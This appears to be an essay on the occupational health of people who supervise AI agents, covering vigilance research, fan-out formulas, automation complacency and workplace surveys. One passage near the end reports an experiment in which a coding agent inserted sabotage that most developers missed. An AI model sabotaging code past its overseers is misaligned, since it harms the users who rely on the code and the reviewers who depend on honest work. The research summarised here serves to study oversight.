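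The paper is mainly about AI that employers use for safety, and the line between protection and surveillance. The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *AI Act & AI Systems for Occupational Health and Safety* summarises its conclusions, which include strict limits or bans on emotion recognition and intensive monitoring of employees. Such restrictions matter for any plan to detect overload automatically. The AI Act's preamble treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, so a camera used to detect drooping eyelids may be lawful where one used to detect frustration is not.

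### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a car that Uber was testing in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the car as its safety operator. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake.

The NTSB found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Vasquez was looking down until about a second before the crash. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and said her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Police found that the phone had been streaming a television talent show. Her lawyers later said she was only listening to it and had been looking at work messages on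 another phone.

The NTSB also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. Some months before the crash, the company had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Its cameras could have shown managers whether operators were watching the road, but it rarely reviewed the recordings. After the crash, it brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators in real time.

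Only Vasquez faced a criminal charge. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

A limit on hours might not have prevented Herzberg's death, because a rested person can also look at a phone. The second operator is the more relevant safeguard, because a colleague could have watched the road or told Vasquez to put the phone away, and would have broken up the monotony of driving the same test routes alone at night.

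### Whether blame settles on the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an overseer in this position a "moral crumple zone". In a 2019 article of that name, she compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator, as the nearest person, takes the blame even with little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

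One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Afterwards, it was easier to say that the operators had misread the situation than to explain that the panel had misled them. Elish also discusses the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and left the pilots to handle an unfamiliar emergency. In both cases, automation had made the human's job harder just when people most expected the human to succeed.

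Critics usually reply that some overseers are at fault. Vasquez had one central duty and knew what it was, and Uber prohibited operators from using their phones while driving. She was not overwhelmed by information. If the law excused everyone who stopped paying attention to a machine, overseers would have less reason to stay alert, and the people who depend on them would be less safe. Blaming her also doesn't rule out blaming Uber, since the NTSB found fault with both.

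That reply seems right about Vasquez, but it does not explain why she alone was prosecuted. Complacency is a predictable effect of watching a system that hardly ever fails, and Uber was better able than she was to plan for it. The reply also works less well for someone like Ruth. If she approves a fraudulent refund because four requests arrived in the same minute, she has not neglected a clear duty, because her employer gave her one she could not perform.

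Limits on load would help to distinguish carelessness from overwork. If the employer kept Ruth's queue within a tested limit and she approved the refund while watching television, it would be fair to blame her. If the employer exceeded the limit, the record would show that. Without a limit, a manager can always say she should have been more careful.

### Setting a limit without a known threshold

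Nobody has established how much AI oversight a worker can do before it becomes harmful. Schulte, Kander and colleagues (2026), in *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, reviewed 216 sources published between 2010 and August 2025. Of these, 99 dealt with stress, fatigue and similar effects of more intense work, but most of the empirical studies collected data at a single point in time and could not show cause and effect. The review found few empirical studies of AI agents. Fewer than half of its sources proposed controls, and hardly any had tested them.

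A specific numerical limit is more uncertain than the general principle. Schulte and colleagues still include workload assessment, varied tasks and rest breaks among the possible controls, and these would impose little burden if they proved unnecessary. A legal maximum of four agents would impose a much greater burden, and the review has no evidence that four is better than six. The early limit on controllers' hours partly answers this objection, because regulators adopted it from another job without first finding a threshold. But people in every job need sleep, so a limit on hours transfers between jobs more easily than a limit on agents does.

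A single ratio is hard to defend even within one company because tasks differ. Suppose each of Ruth's six agents sends her 10 requests an hour, and each request takes 45 seconds to check. She then spends 45 minutes of every hour on approvals. If an update makes the agents twice as fast, they will produce 90 minutes of checking an hour. If another update makes them more reliable, so that each sends only two requests an hour, approvals will take nine minutes and she will spend the rest of the hour watching. The ratio is six to one in all three cases, although the second workload is impossible and the third is dull.

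Researchers have a formula that uses this kind of timing to estimate how many machines one person can supervise. A law could limit the time an overseer spends on requests rather than the number of agents. Employers could measure that time from the software's logs, although it would not show how difficult each decision was.

Rapid change in AI is a problem for any fixed numerical limit. Jetha and Bowring (2026), in *How can occupational health and safety research adapt*, warn that rigorous findings about AI at work may be obsolete by the time they appear. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by arguing that agents are improving too quickly. If they are right, a ratio written into a statute may also fail to keep up.

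Jetha and Bowring suggest yearly scans of the evidence and reviews that researchers keep updating. A regulator could likewise put the duty to limit load in the law and the figures in guidance that it revises each year. It could also require each employer to set a limit, test it with planted errors and repeat the test after every major update. This would allow limits to vary by task, but it would leave the first decision to the employer, who saves money by setting the limit high. Breaks and limits on continuous screen time are easier to set in law, because they depend less on what the agents can do.

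## What laboratory experiments show about people who monitor automation

In the 1940s, psychologists began testing whether monitoring harms the people who do it or the quality of their work. In most of their experiments, a person watches a display on which almost nothing happens, a task fairly similar to Ruth's review of thirty faultless transcripts.

### The clock test

During the Second World War, British airmen searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching radar screens for faint blips. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Academies Press book about tank crews.

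Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved around a plain white dial, one step every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, the pointer skipped a step and the volunteer had to report it. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* reports that some people watched for one hour, some for two hours, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break in between.

Detections fell by about 10% after half an hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. The volunteers who took the break recovered completely. Researchers have confirmed many times that people detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch, a pattern called the vigilance decrement. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

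Britain's two-hour limit on continuous duty for air traffic controllers therefore comes long after most of this decline, although controllers do much more than wait for rare signals. People who read transcripts might do better with shorter, more frequent breaks. In a 1958 experiment described in *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

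The evidence is less clear for people who watch several sources at once, as Ruth does. In a 1963 experiment, people who monitored three displays got worse from the first signal. In other experiments in the 1960s, people watched between six and 36 sources for several hours and showed little or no decline, though they missed many signals throughout. Hemmerich and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, add that the decline doesn't always appear and may be easier to see in a group's average than in one person's results. A group average is enough to support a rule about breaks, which applies to everyone, but it would not prove that Ruth was inattentive at a particular moment.

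### Whether watching is stressful

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) reviewed the evidence in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* and concluded that this kind of watching is mentally demanding, which psychologists had previously doubted, though they considered it tedious. The evidence included people's ratings of their own workload and stress, physiological signs of stress, and ultrasound measurements of blood flow to the brain. Watching made people more distressed and less engaged, and harder tasks had a larger effect.

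In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (2003), for example, Grier, Warm and colleagues asked 64 undergraduates to act as quality inspectors in an electronics factory. Each student sat alone in a sound chamber for 50 minutes, without a watch or phone, while a row of three dots flashed up every three seconds. One row in 20 was "faulty" because an outer dot was half a centimetre too far from the middle one.

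Half the students pressed a key for each faulty part. The others pressed it for each good part, a routine that other psychologists had designed to make people respond mindlessly. Both groups rated their workload near the top of the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that covers mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. If people miss faults because they have stopped making an effort, the second group should have found the job easier than the first. Both groups also reported more worry and distress, and less engagement, than students who had sorted playing cards.

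But the card sorters worked for only four minutes, so the comparison can't show whether the strain came from watching or from doing anything repetitive for 50 minutes in a closed chamber. Also, only 16 students in each group filled in the stress questionnaire.

Researchers can measure hormones to check people's self-reports. In a 1971 experiment, Frankenhaeuser and colleagues compared a busy task, in which people worked buttons, levers and pedals, with a dull one, in which they watched for slightly brighter lights. Over three hours, adrenaline and noradrenaline rose during both tasks. This supports Safe Work Australia's decision to treat monotony as a hazard alongside overload.

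### Why attention declines

Warm and colleagues explain the decline by treating attention as a limited supply that watching uses up and rest restores. Other psychologists believe the supply stays the same but people gradually devote less of it to the task, because their minds wander or the effort no longer seems worthwhile.

In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) compared the two accounts by telling some people how well they were doing. They had 595 students watch characters flash on a screen for nine minutes and press a key whenever they saw a zero. Everyone got a 10-second pause between blocks, but only half saw an accuracy score during it. Students who saw no score became steadily worse at telling zeros from other characters, while those who saw one hardly declined.

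Robison and colleagues argue that depletion cannot explain why feedback helped, because a score on a screen does not give anyone a rest. Drody and colleagues (2025), in *Inattention over time-on-task*, likewise found that motivating instructions reduced the decline in performance. These findings seriously challenge the idea that watching simply exhausts people. However, nine minutes may be too short for exhaustion to set in, and Robison and colleagues list several earlier experiments in which feedback did not help.

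Researchers also disagree about what gets worse. McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, attribute the decline to lapses, guesses and a shift in how readily people report a signal. They found no loss in people's ability to tell signals apart. If that is right, Ruth could still recognise a bad refund late in the morning, but after hours of good ones she might want stronger evidence before flagging it. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and say no single theory fully accounts for it.

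The dispute affects an employer's choice of remedy. People need rest if watching depletes them, but if they disengage, feedback or more varied work might help as much, and would cost less than a second overseer. Feedback requires a known right answer, though, so Ruth could get an accurate score only on errors that her employer had planted. This again raises the risk that the employer will use her scores to discipline her.

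Better performance would not prove that she was under less strain, either. In a 1991 experiment, Warm and colleagues gave people brief whiffs of scented air as they watched for signals. The scent helped them detect more, but they found the task just as demanding and stressful. An employer could therefore fix the missed refunds without fixing the health problem.

### What automation leaves for people to do

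Ruth also has to take over when an agent fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation makes taking over harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the remaining tasks, which tend to be difficult. The operator also gets less practice and loses track of what the system is doing. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents, and add that people who learn a job with AI may never develop the basic skills they need to check it.

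The agents settle small refunds and send Ruth the large ones. She learned to judge suspicious claims by handling hundreds of ordinary ones before the agents were introduced. A colleague who joins next year will start with the $400 claims, without that practice.

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published an experiment in which volunteers made decisions in a simulated navigation task with help from an expert system, an early kind of AI. When the system failed, people who had left the decisions to it were slower to make their own and understood the situation less well. Those who had kept a larger part in the decisions were less affected. This is a reason to be careful about relieving Ruth of work, since an overseer with nothing to decide may be slow when she does have to act.

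Slow recovery doesn't appear in every task. A simulator study published by Caltrans, California's transport department, found no clear difference in how well people avoided obstacles when driving manually and after taking over from an automated car. Steering around an obstacle is a practised reaction, but someone overseeing an AI agent may first have to work out what it has been doing for the past hour.

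Neither experiment measured the loss of skill, which would take months or years. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, a recent review of how to test military AI agents, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) say that agents increase the load on supervisors and leave them less time to intervene. The review does not measure the loss of skill either, or assess how to test supervision, which would require experiments on people.

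### Whether training prevents complacency

Researchers had studied complacency, which the NTSB criticised Uber for neglecting, well before the Tempe crash, and Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed that research in 2010. In the best-known experiment, from 1993, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. The volunteers caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. People whose only task was to watch the engines caught nearly all the failures.

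Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, draw on that review in designing a cyber-security display for submarines. They note that complacency gets worse when people are busy and when the automation is consistently reliable. Both conditions apply to Ruth at two in the afternoon, when she has four requests from agents that are nearly always right.

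Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices become complacent when monitoring automation, and that practice alone does not overcome this. They found that automation bias, in which people follow a system's wrong advice, also affects both groups, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. These findings count against employers who rely on telling overseers to be careful, and support placing training low in the hierarchy of controls.

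Training that lets people see automation fail seems to help. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey taught 24 people to diagnose faults in a simulated process plant with an automated aid. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Conklin and colleagues propose something similar during the work itself, where the system would periodically send people some cases to review even when it could handle them alone.

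People learn to ignore an unreliable system. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and said that 83% were false alarms. So an employer can't make an AI agent safe by having it ask for approval more often, because a worker who sees almost nothing but harmless requests will learn to disregard them.

### How many agents one person can supervise

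Engineers who study teams of robots use a measure called fan-out, an estimate of how many automated systems one person can supervise at once. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, relate it to how long a robot stays active and how much of the operator's time it takes. A common version of the formula uses the time R that an agent runs on its own and the time A for which it then needs attention:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{R}{A} + 1$$

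While one agent runs for R minutes, the overseer has time to deal with R/A others. Adding the running agent itself gives the total.

Suppose the retailer moves Ruth to agents that investigate missing parcels. Each one runs for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of her attention. In 20 minutes she can attend to five other agents, so the fan-out is 6. But each agent takes four minutes of every 24-minute cycle, so six agents take all 24. Her utilisation, the share of her working time she spends attending to systems, is 100%. She has no time to reconsider a difficult case or go to the bathroom.

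Some researchers therefore use a ceiling of 70%. That gives Ruth 16.8 minutes of attention per cycle, enough for four agents (16 minutes) but not five (20 minutes).

The ceiling owes much to a 2007 experiment by Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, in which 42 US Navy personnel each redirected eight, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. With 16 missiles, people performed clearly worse and lost track of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain proposed that performance drops significantly when people are busy more than 70% of the time, and pointed to a similar decline among air traffic controllers with too many aircraft. Navy personnel are closer to real operators than students are, but testing only three missile counts could not locate an exact threshold, and redirecting missiles has little in common with chasing parcels. The 70% figure is a reasonable starting point for an employer's own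 tests, but it would be hard to defend as a legal maximum, especially since it predicts poor performance rather than illness.

The basic formula also ignores waiting. In student slides from MIT, Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, describe delays of several kinds. A drone waits while its operator understands and solves its problem, while the operator is busy with other drones, and while the operator has yet to respond to a new situation. Ruth's four minutes already cover the time she needs to solve a problem. Adding the other delays as W gives:

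$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{R}{A + W} + 1$$

If each parcel agent waits two minutes for her, the fan-out falls from 6 to 4.3. If it waits five, the figure is 3.2.

The wait depends on how many agents she has, because their requests overlap. The table compares agents that take turns perfectly with agents whose times vary randomly around the same averages, 20 minutes of running and four minutes of attention. The waits come from a standard queueing model that assumes exponentially distributed times.

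| Agents | Ruth's utilisation if they take turns perfectly | Average wait if timing is random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 1.5 minutes |
| 4 | 67% | 2.6 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 4.0 minutes |
| 6 | 100% | 5.7 minutes |

With six agents, the average wait is longer than the four minutes Ruth needs to solve the problem. Putting the 2.6-minute wait for four agents into the formula gives a fan-out of almost exactly 4, which happens to match the 70% ceiling.

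When Cummings and Paul Mitchell added waiting time to a simulation of drone control in 2008, the number of drones one operator could handle fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators were slow to notice that a drone needed them. The formula counts each minute a drone waits as a minute of the operator's attention. That makes sense for a drone running out of fuel but is rather strict for a parcel agent that can safely sit idle.

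Ruth also has to judge how long an agent can run unchecked. If she trusts it for 20 minutes but it tends to go wrong after 10, its useful running time is 10 minutes and the fan-out is only 3.5, even before any waiting. Estimates based on perfect judgment of running time will be too high.

The same method applies to her original job, in which approvals for six refund agents took 45 minutes of every hour, or 75% of her time. A 70% ceiling would allow only five agents. The ceiling would not help if more reliable agents left her with little to do but watch, so a utilisation rule would also need to provide for breaks or varied work.

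Researchers at Coventry University concluded that one person could monitor five automated vehicles without being overwhelmed. Participants only monitored the vehicles and never had to assist or drive them, so the finding does not contradict China's limit of three driverless taxis per person.

### From missed signals to illness

Most of these experiments measure mistakes, while safety law mainly addresses injury and illness. They are also short. Robison and colleagues' task lasted nine minutes. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, had 123 people watch for targets while steering in a driving simulator. That task is more like a busy job, but it lasted only about 12 minutes. Participants are often students who take part for course credit and do not risk losing a job.

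These features could bias the results in either direction. A student with nothing at stake may give up sooner than Ruth would, so the experiments may exaggerate how quickly overseers stop paying attention. But the student goes home after an hour, so the experiments may miss strain that builds up over months. A nine-minute task can't show whether an overseer eventually gets used to the work or burns out.

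A few older studies used conditions closer to those of a working day. In 1989 Warm and colleagues had people work three consecutive 12-hour days, with hour-long watching tasks between spells of data entry. Participants became more drowsy, strained and tired over each day and over the week, and reported more physical complaints. In another experiment that year, an hour of watching increased muscle tension and gave headaches to people prone to them. During three hours of simulated sentry duty, US soldiers went from feeling vigorous to tired and took longer to spot targets. The researchers recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour.

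Such findings are probably enough to justify cheap precautions where the law covers psychological harm. An Australian employer who knew of them would struggle to explain why its overseers read transcripts for three hours without a break. The findings would be much weaker support for an American citation under the general duty clause, because none of the studies followed people long enough to show that the tiredness and headaches led to serious physical harm.

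## What surveys and workplace studies show about people who supervise AI agents

Since 2025, researchers have also studied people who use AI agents in real jobs, mostly by asking how they feel or watching what they do. Much of this research includes software developers, whose jobs differ from Ruth's in ways that affect how well the findings apply to her.

### The "brain fry" survey

In March 2026, the Harvard Business Review published a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers by researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* reports that the survey asked whether people had ever had mental fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools" beyond their cognitive capacity. Of those who used AI, 14% said yes. The researchers call this "AI brain fry", and people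 described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, slower decisions and headaches. The Decoder reports that the share was 26% in marketing departments and 6% in legal ones.

The researchers also compared groups within the sample. The figures below on oversight and quitting come from Rogelberg's *'AI brain fry' is real* (2026), and those on decisions, errors and burnout come from Search Engine Journal.

| Group | What they reported | Difference from others |
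|---|---|---|
| People whose AI work needed more oversight | Mental effort | 14% more |
| | Mental fatigue | 12% more |
| | Information overload | 19% more |
| People who had experienced brain fry | Decision fatigue | 33% higher |
| | Minor errors | 11% higher |
| | Major errors | 39% higher |
| | Intention to quit | 34%, against 25% |
| People who used AI to replace repetitive tasks | Burnout | 15% lower |

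Rogelberg gives reading and interpreting text written by a language model as an example of heavy oversight, and an AI agent that completes administrative tasks as an example of light oversight. So working with an agent did not in itself count as heavy oversight. Ruth is closer to the heavy end because she reads requests and transcripts all day, but the comparison doesn't show how someone with six agents would score.

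In contrast to the other results, handing repetitive tasks to AI was associated with less burnout, though not with less mental fatigue. Burnout is a chronic state of exhaustion and negative feelings about work, while brain fry is a short-term overload of attention and memory. The agents spare Ruth hundreds of ordinary refunds, which may make her job less dispiriting, but the disputed refunds that remain may still exhaust her by four o'clock. An employer who measured only burnout could overlook her fatigue and conclude that the agents had solved the problem.

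Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes the researchers' advice that AI agents cannot "be stacked indefinitely on a single user", and that employers should treat mental fatigue from AI as a new kind of workplace risk. The researchers also found that people reported higher productivity with up to three AI tools and lower productivity with four or more. This gives some support for limiting how many agents one person supervises, but very little help in choosing the limit, because the finding is about tools rather than agents. Someone might use a chatbot, an image generator and a transcription service without supervising any of them, while Ruth's six agents could count as one tool.

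### What a single survey can establish

The question's wording makes the 14% hard to interpret. Because it includes the word "ever," a yes could come from someone who had one bad afternoon or someone who goes home exhausted every day. The question also combines using AI with overseeing it. It counts only fatigue that respondents attribute to AI, so an equally tired worker who blames their manager would say no.

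The comparisons between groups have a different weakness. The same people answered all the questions at one time, so their answers can't show whether oversight caused the exhaustion. Heavy oversight may well tire people, but overworked people may also turn to more AI tools to cope, and people who are already exhausted may find any checking a burden. Axios reports that the workers most at risk were early adopters, and one of the researchers described some of those affected as "really high performers", who may have been overworked before AI arrived. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* is fairly careful on this point, suggesting only that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion.

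Nobody counted the actual errors, either. People with brain fry scored 39% higher on a measure of how often they thought they made major mistakes, but that doesn't mean they made 39% more. A worker who feels foggy may notice and remember more slips, while a complacent worker who approves everything may report none because she never finds out what she missed.

The sample is large enough for the overall figures, but the comparisons between groups are less certain. At most about 208 of the 1,488 respondents reported brain fry, and fewer if some of the 1,488 did not use AI. If the sample were random, the nine-point gap in intention to quit would have a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the true gap could be anywhere from about two to 16 points. The survey covered only full-time employees, so it would tend to miss the worst cases, such as people who had already left work because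 of exhaustion.

BCG also has a commercial interest, since it advises companies on adopting AI. The researchers propose the kind of remedies consultancies sell, such as redesigning jobs and training staff to manage AI workloads. But BCG has little reason to frighten clients away from AI. Its commercial interest is a good reason for other researchers to repeat the survey, preferably with the same workers every few months.

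Despite these weaknesses, the survey is useful for safety law. An Australian business must look for hazards and consult its workers even if no one has proved cause and effect, and these results are reason enough to ask the workers who supervise its AI agents similar questions. In the United States, publicity about the survey might help OSHA show that an industry recognises the fatigue as a hazard, but it would not help show that the harm is serious and physical.

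### Eight months at a technology company

Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months observing work at a 200-person American technology company. She attended meetings, watched how people moved between tasks and conducted more than 40 interviews. *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the interviewees worked in engineering, product, design, research and operations, and that the company did not force them to use AI.

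Ye and her co-author, Aruna Ranganathan, found that AI intensified the work. Ye told Counts, who writes for Berkeley's business school, that people took on tasks someone else would once have done. They sent prompts over lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so the pauses in their day disappeared. They also did more things at once, and some ran several agents in the background while they reviewed code or sat in meetings.

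While they were prompting and experimenting, people spoke of momentum and of being able to do more. But when they looked back over their work as a whole, some felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. A questionnaire given mid-task might therefore record enthusiasm from someone who would report strain at the end of the week.

The study covers one company and is still in progress. Without a similar company that lacked AI for comparison, Ye and Ranganathan cannot say how much of the intensity came from the technology and how much from a busy year. Rogelberg writes that the heavier workload led to more burnout, but in Quiroz-Gutierrez's account the researchers warn of burnout and did not measure it.

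Workers often took on the extra work voluntarily, so laws about allocated work or quotas would miss much of it. Even under a broader duty, an inspector who asked who set the workload would often be told that the worker had. Ye suggests that companies group non-urgent AI output into batches and protect periods of uninterrupted work. These measures are cheap and don't depend on proving who was responsible.

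### Developers who supervise coding agents

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 who used AI agents that write code and run commands. Of these developers, 83% said agents had reduced their workload, and 72% said tasks took less mental effort. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half of the sample reported both a benefit and this level of demand. The most demanding activities were reviewing code they had not written, tracking changes across files and agents, and not knowing whether the output was right.

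These answers are compatible because an agent can save a developer an afternoon of typing but leave an hour of hard reading. Whether that is healthier depends on how the developer uses the remaining time. At the company the Berkeley researchers studied, workers usually filled it with more work.

Developers who found supervision more demanding also tended to report less satisfaction and more self-doubt. For example, finding it demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks had a correlation of 0.34 with being less satisfied with the work (1 would be a perfect correlation), which leaves most of the variation between people unexplained. One developer said the move from writing code to reviewing it "changes how engineering fatigue feels over a long work week".

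The survey shares some of the BCG survey's limits. Wu and colleagues wrote their own questions instead of using an established scale. They recruited people through LinkedIn, referrals and a paid survey platform, and kept only 203 of 583 responses after removing those that were incomplete, rushed, duplicated or otherwise suspect. Five of the rejected responses came from self-identified bots or language models. Wu and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which experienced developers believed AI had sped them up when they had taken 19% longer. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, but people may still be poor judges of how much work a tool saves them.

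Wu and colleagues also asked how closely developers check the actions agents request. About 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as connecting to an outside service, without close review. The figure was nearly as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully read most or all of the agents' code. Developers who knew of security incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not, even after Wu and colleagues accounted for how much each group used agents.

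The 2025 interviews in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* help explain this behaviour. Developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They set limits beforehand, planned the task with it and checked the result. With so much to check, they took shortcuts. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the agent's summary. Others trusted the agent most on the subjects they knew least about, including one who released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Each correction could also mean reviewing everything again, since the agent might have changed something else. The interviewees gave their agents fairly small tasks, so they had less need for live monitoring than someone whose agent runs all day.

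### Running several agents at once

In the study closest to Ruth's situation with six agents, *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents in parallel. Eight usually ran three. All 14 described coordinating and monitoring the agents as a burden, and some would return to an agent and find that it had been waiting for an answer. Waiting for code to compile had served as an unscheduled rest break, but one participant said those idle minutes had gone because, with five or six agents running, there was always another question to answer.

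Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that shows which agents need attention, and tested it with 16 developers who worked on matched coding tasks with and without it. With the dashboard, the developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and reported less effort keeping track of the agents. This is some of the first evidence that an engineering control can lighten an overseer's load, though it comes from short sessions run by the people who designed the tool. The developers also supervised an average of one more agent at peak, and did not feel significantly more in control. An employer could use such a dashboard to reduce Ruth's workload or to assign her a seventh agent.

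In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded how people supervised an agent that uses a web browser. Twenty people each completed 20 tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget. Some almost never intervened, some intervened often, some stepped in briefly and handed control back, and others took over late and finished the job themselves. They intervened to correct errors, to state a preference they had left out, or to get past a page the agent could not handle.

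On the standard tasks, the agent worked for 93 seconds on average and the person for 24. The basic fan-out formula would turn those times into almost five agents per person (93 ÷ 24 + 1 = 4.9). That is surely too many, because the 24 seconds leave out the time the person spent watching the agent and deciding whether to act. Someone busy with four other agents would have missed many chances to act. A legal limit based on software logs would have the same problem if the logs recorded only clicks, because overseers would appear much less busy than they are.

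### Security operations centres

Analysts in a security operations centre watch an organisation's networks for attacks. They resemble Ruth more than developers do in that they do not choose how many alerts arrive. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners about using language models under time pressure and identified 15 uses.

The longest study followed 45 analysts at one organisation for ten months and recorded 3,090 questions they asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises the results: about 31% of the questions were about understanding computer commands, and 22% were about writing or editing text. Conklin and colleagues add that the analysts used the model to make sense of events and made the final decisions themselves.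 They consulted the model rather than supervising it, so the study offers little evidence about a job like Ruth's, where the agent acts and the person approves.

For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers took jobs as analysts in a working centre, then built an AI agent and observed how their colleagues used it. They also describe an earlier test with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written by AI alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. Analysts who wrote summaries with AI's help could save effort and produce more consistent ones. This agrees with Endsley and Kiris's finding that people cope better with automation when they stay more involved in the work.

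### Evidence of better working lives, and the missing health data

Some studies find that AI improves people's work. *Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity* (2026) followed three software teams at a large IT consulting firm. Overall satisfaction rose, and the teams completed 59% more work, measured in points for estimated task size. They used GitHub Copilot and an internal chatbot, so the gains may reflect having an AI assistant more than supervising a group of agents. In *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), many software professionals described extra checking, fatigue or anxiety, but others reported no difficulty, including one who said AI had made the job much easier.

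AI may help people with their own tasks but strain them when they have to oversee its work. The BCG results and Wu and colleagues' survey both fit that explanation, but neither followed the same people from one kind of job to the other.

None of these findings includes a measure of sleep, sick leave or diagnosed illness. The closest are the headaches in the BCG survey, which respondents described after researchers asked them about fatigue. For a regulator that must show harm to health, this gap is more serious than the small samples.

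Researchers could collect better evidence without much difficulty. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with an AI customer service assistant at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. The experiment focused mainly on performance, and the assistant did not improve service quality as measured by whether customers had to try again. In a similar experiment, researchers could randomly assign overseers to supervise three or six agents and compare their fatigue, errors and sick leave over a year. Even without an experiment, a company that introduces agents in one team before another could use payroll records to compare the two teams' sick leave.

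### How the findings compare with supervisory control research

Research on supervisory control covers work in which a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and steps in when needed. Studies of office work support several of its predictions. Cummings and Mitchell's simulated drones and Microsoft's coding agents both waited because the people supervising them were slow to notice them. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people check a reliable system less when they are busy. Developers' quick approvals fit that pattern, though Wu and colleagues did not record how reliable each agent was. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers missed sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even with explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code.

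According to Richard and colleagues, more automation often lowers workload in routine operation, even though it makes failures harder to handle. This may help explain the mixture of relief and strain. One developer in the 2025 interviews spent a long time changing a font size because an agent had written the code.

The workload figures are hard to compare. The students in Grier and colleagues' study rated a watching task near the top of a standard workload scale. The developers in Wu and colleagues' study said whether agents had reduced their workload from its previous level. They could report a reduction even if their work was still very demanding.

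A regulator could not fairly cite the BCG, Microsoft and parcel figures as three independent estimates of one limit on how many agents a person can supervise. The BCG respondents reported lower productivity beyond three tools, but BCG was counting tools, not agents. Most of the Microsoft developers ran three agents, but they chose that number themselves, and nobody tested whether five would harm them. The 70% ceiling allowed Ruth four parcel agents, but that number depends entirely on how long each parcel takes.

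The vigilance decrement is even harder to test against this evidence. Unlike laboratory volunteers, developers can usually look away, pause the display or decide how many signals to watch, and few of those interviewed watched their agents continuously. Ruth's transcript reading is closer to the laboratory task than to a developer's work, and she has less control over her pace than most developers. Surveys of developers may therefore understate her strain, although code is probably harder to judge than a refund.

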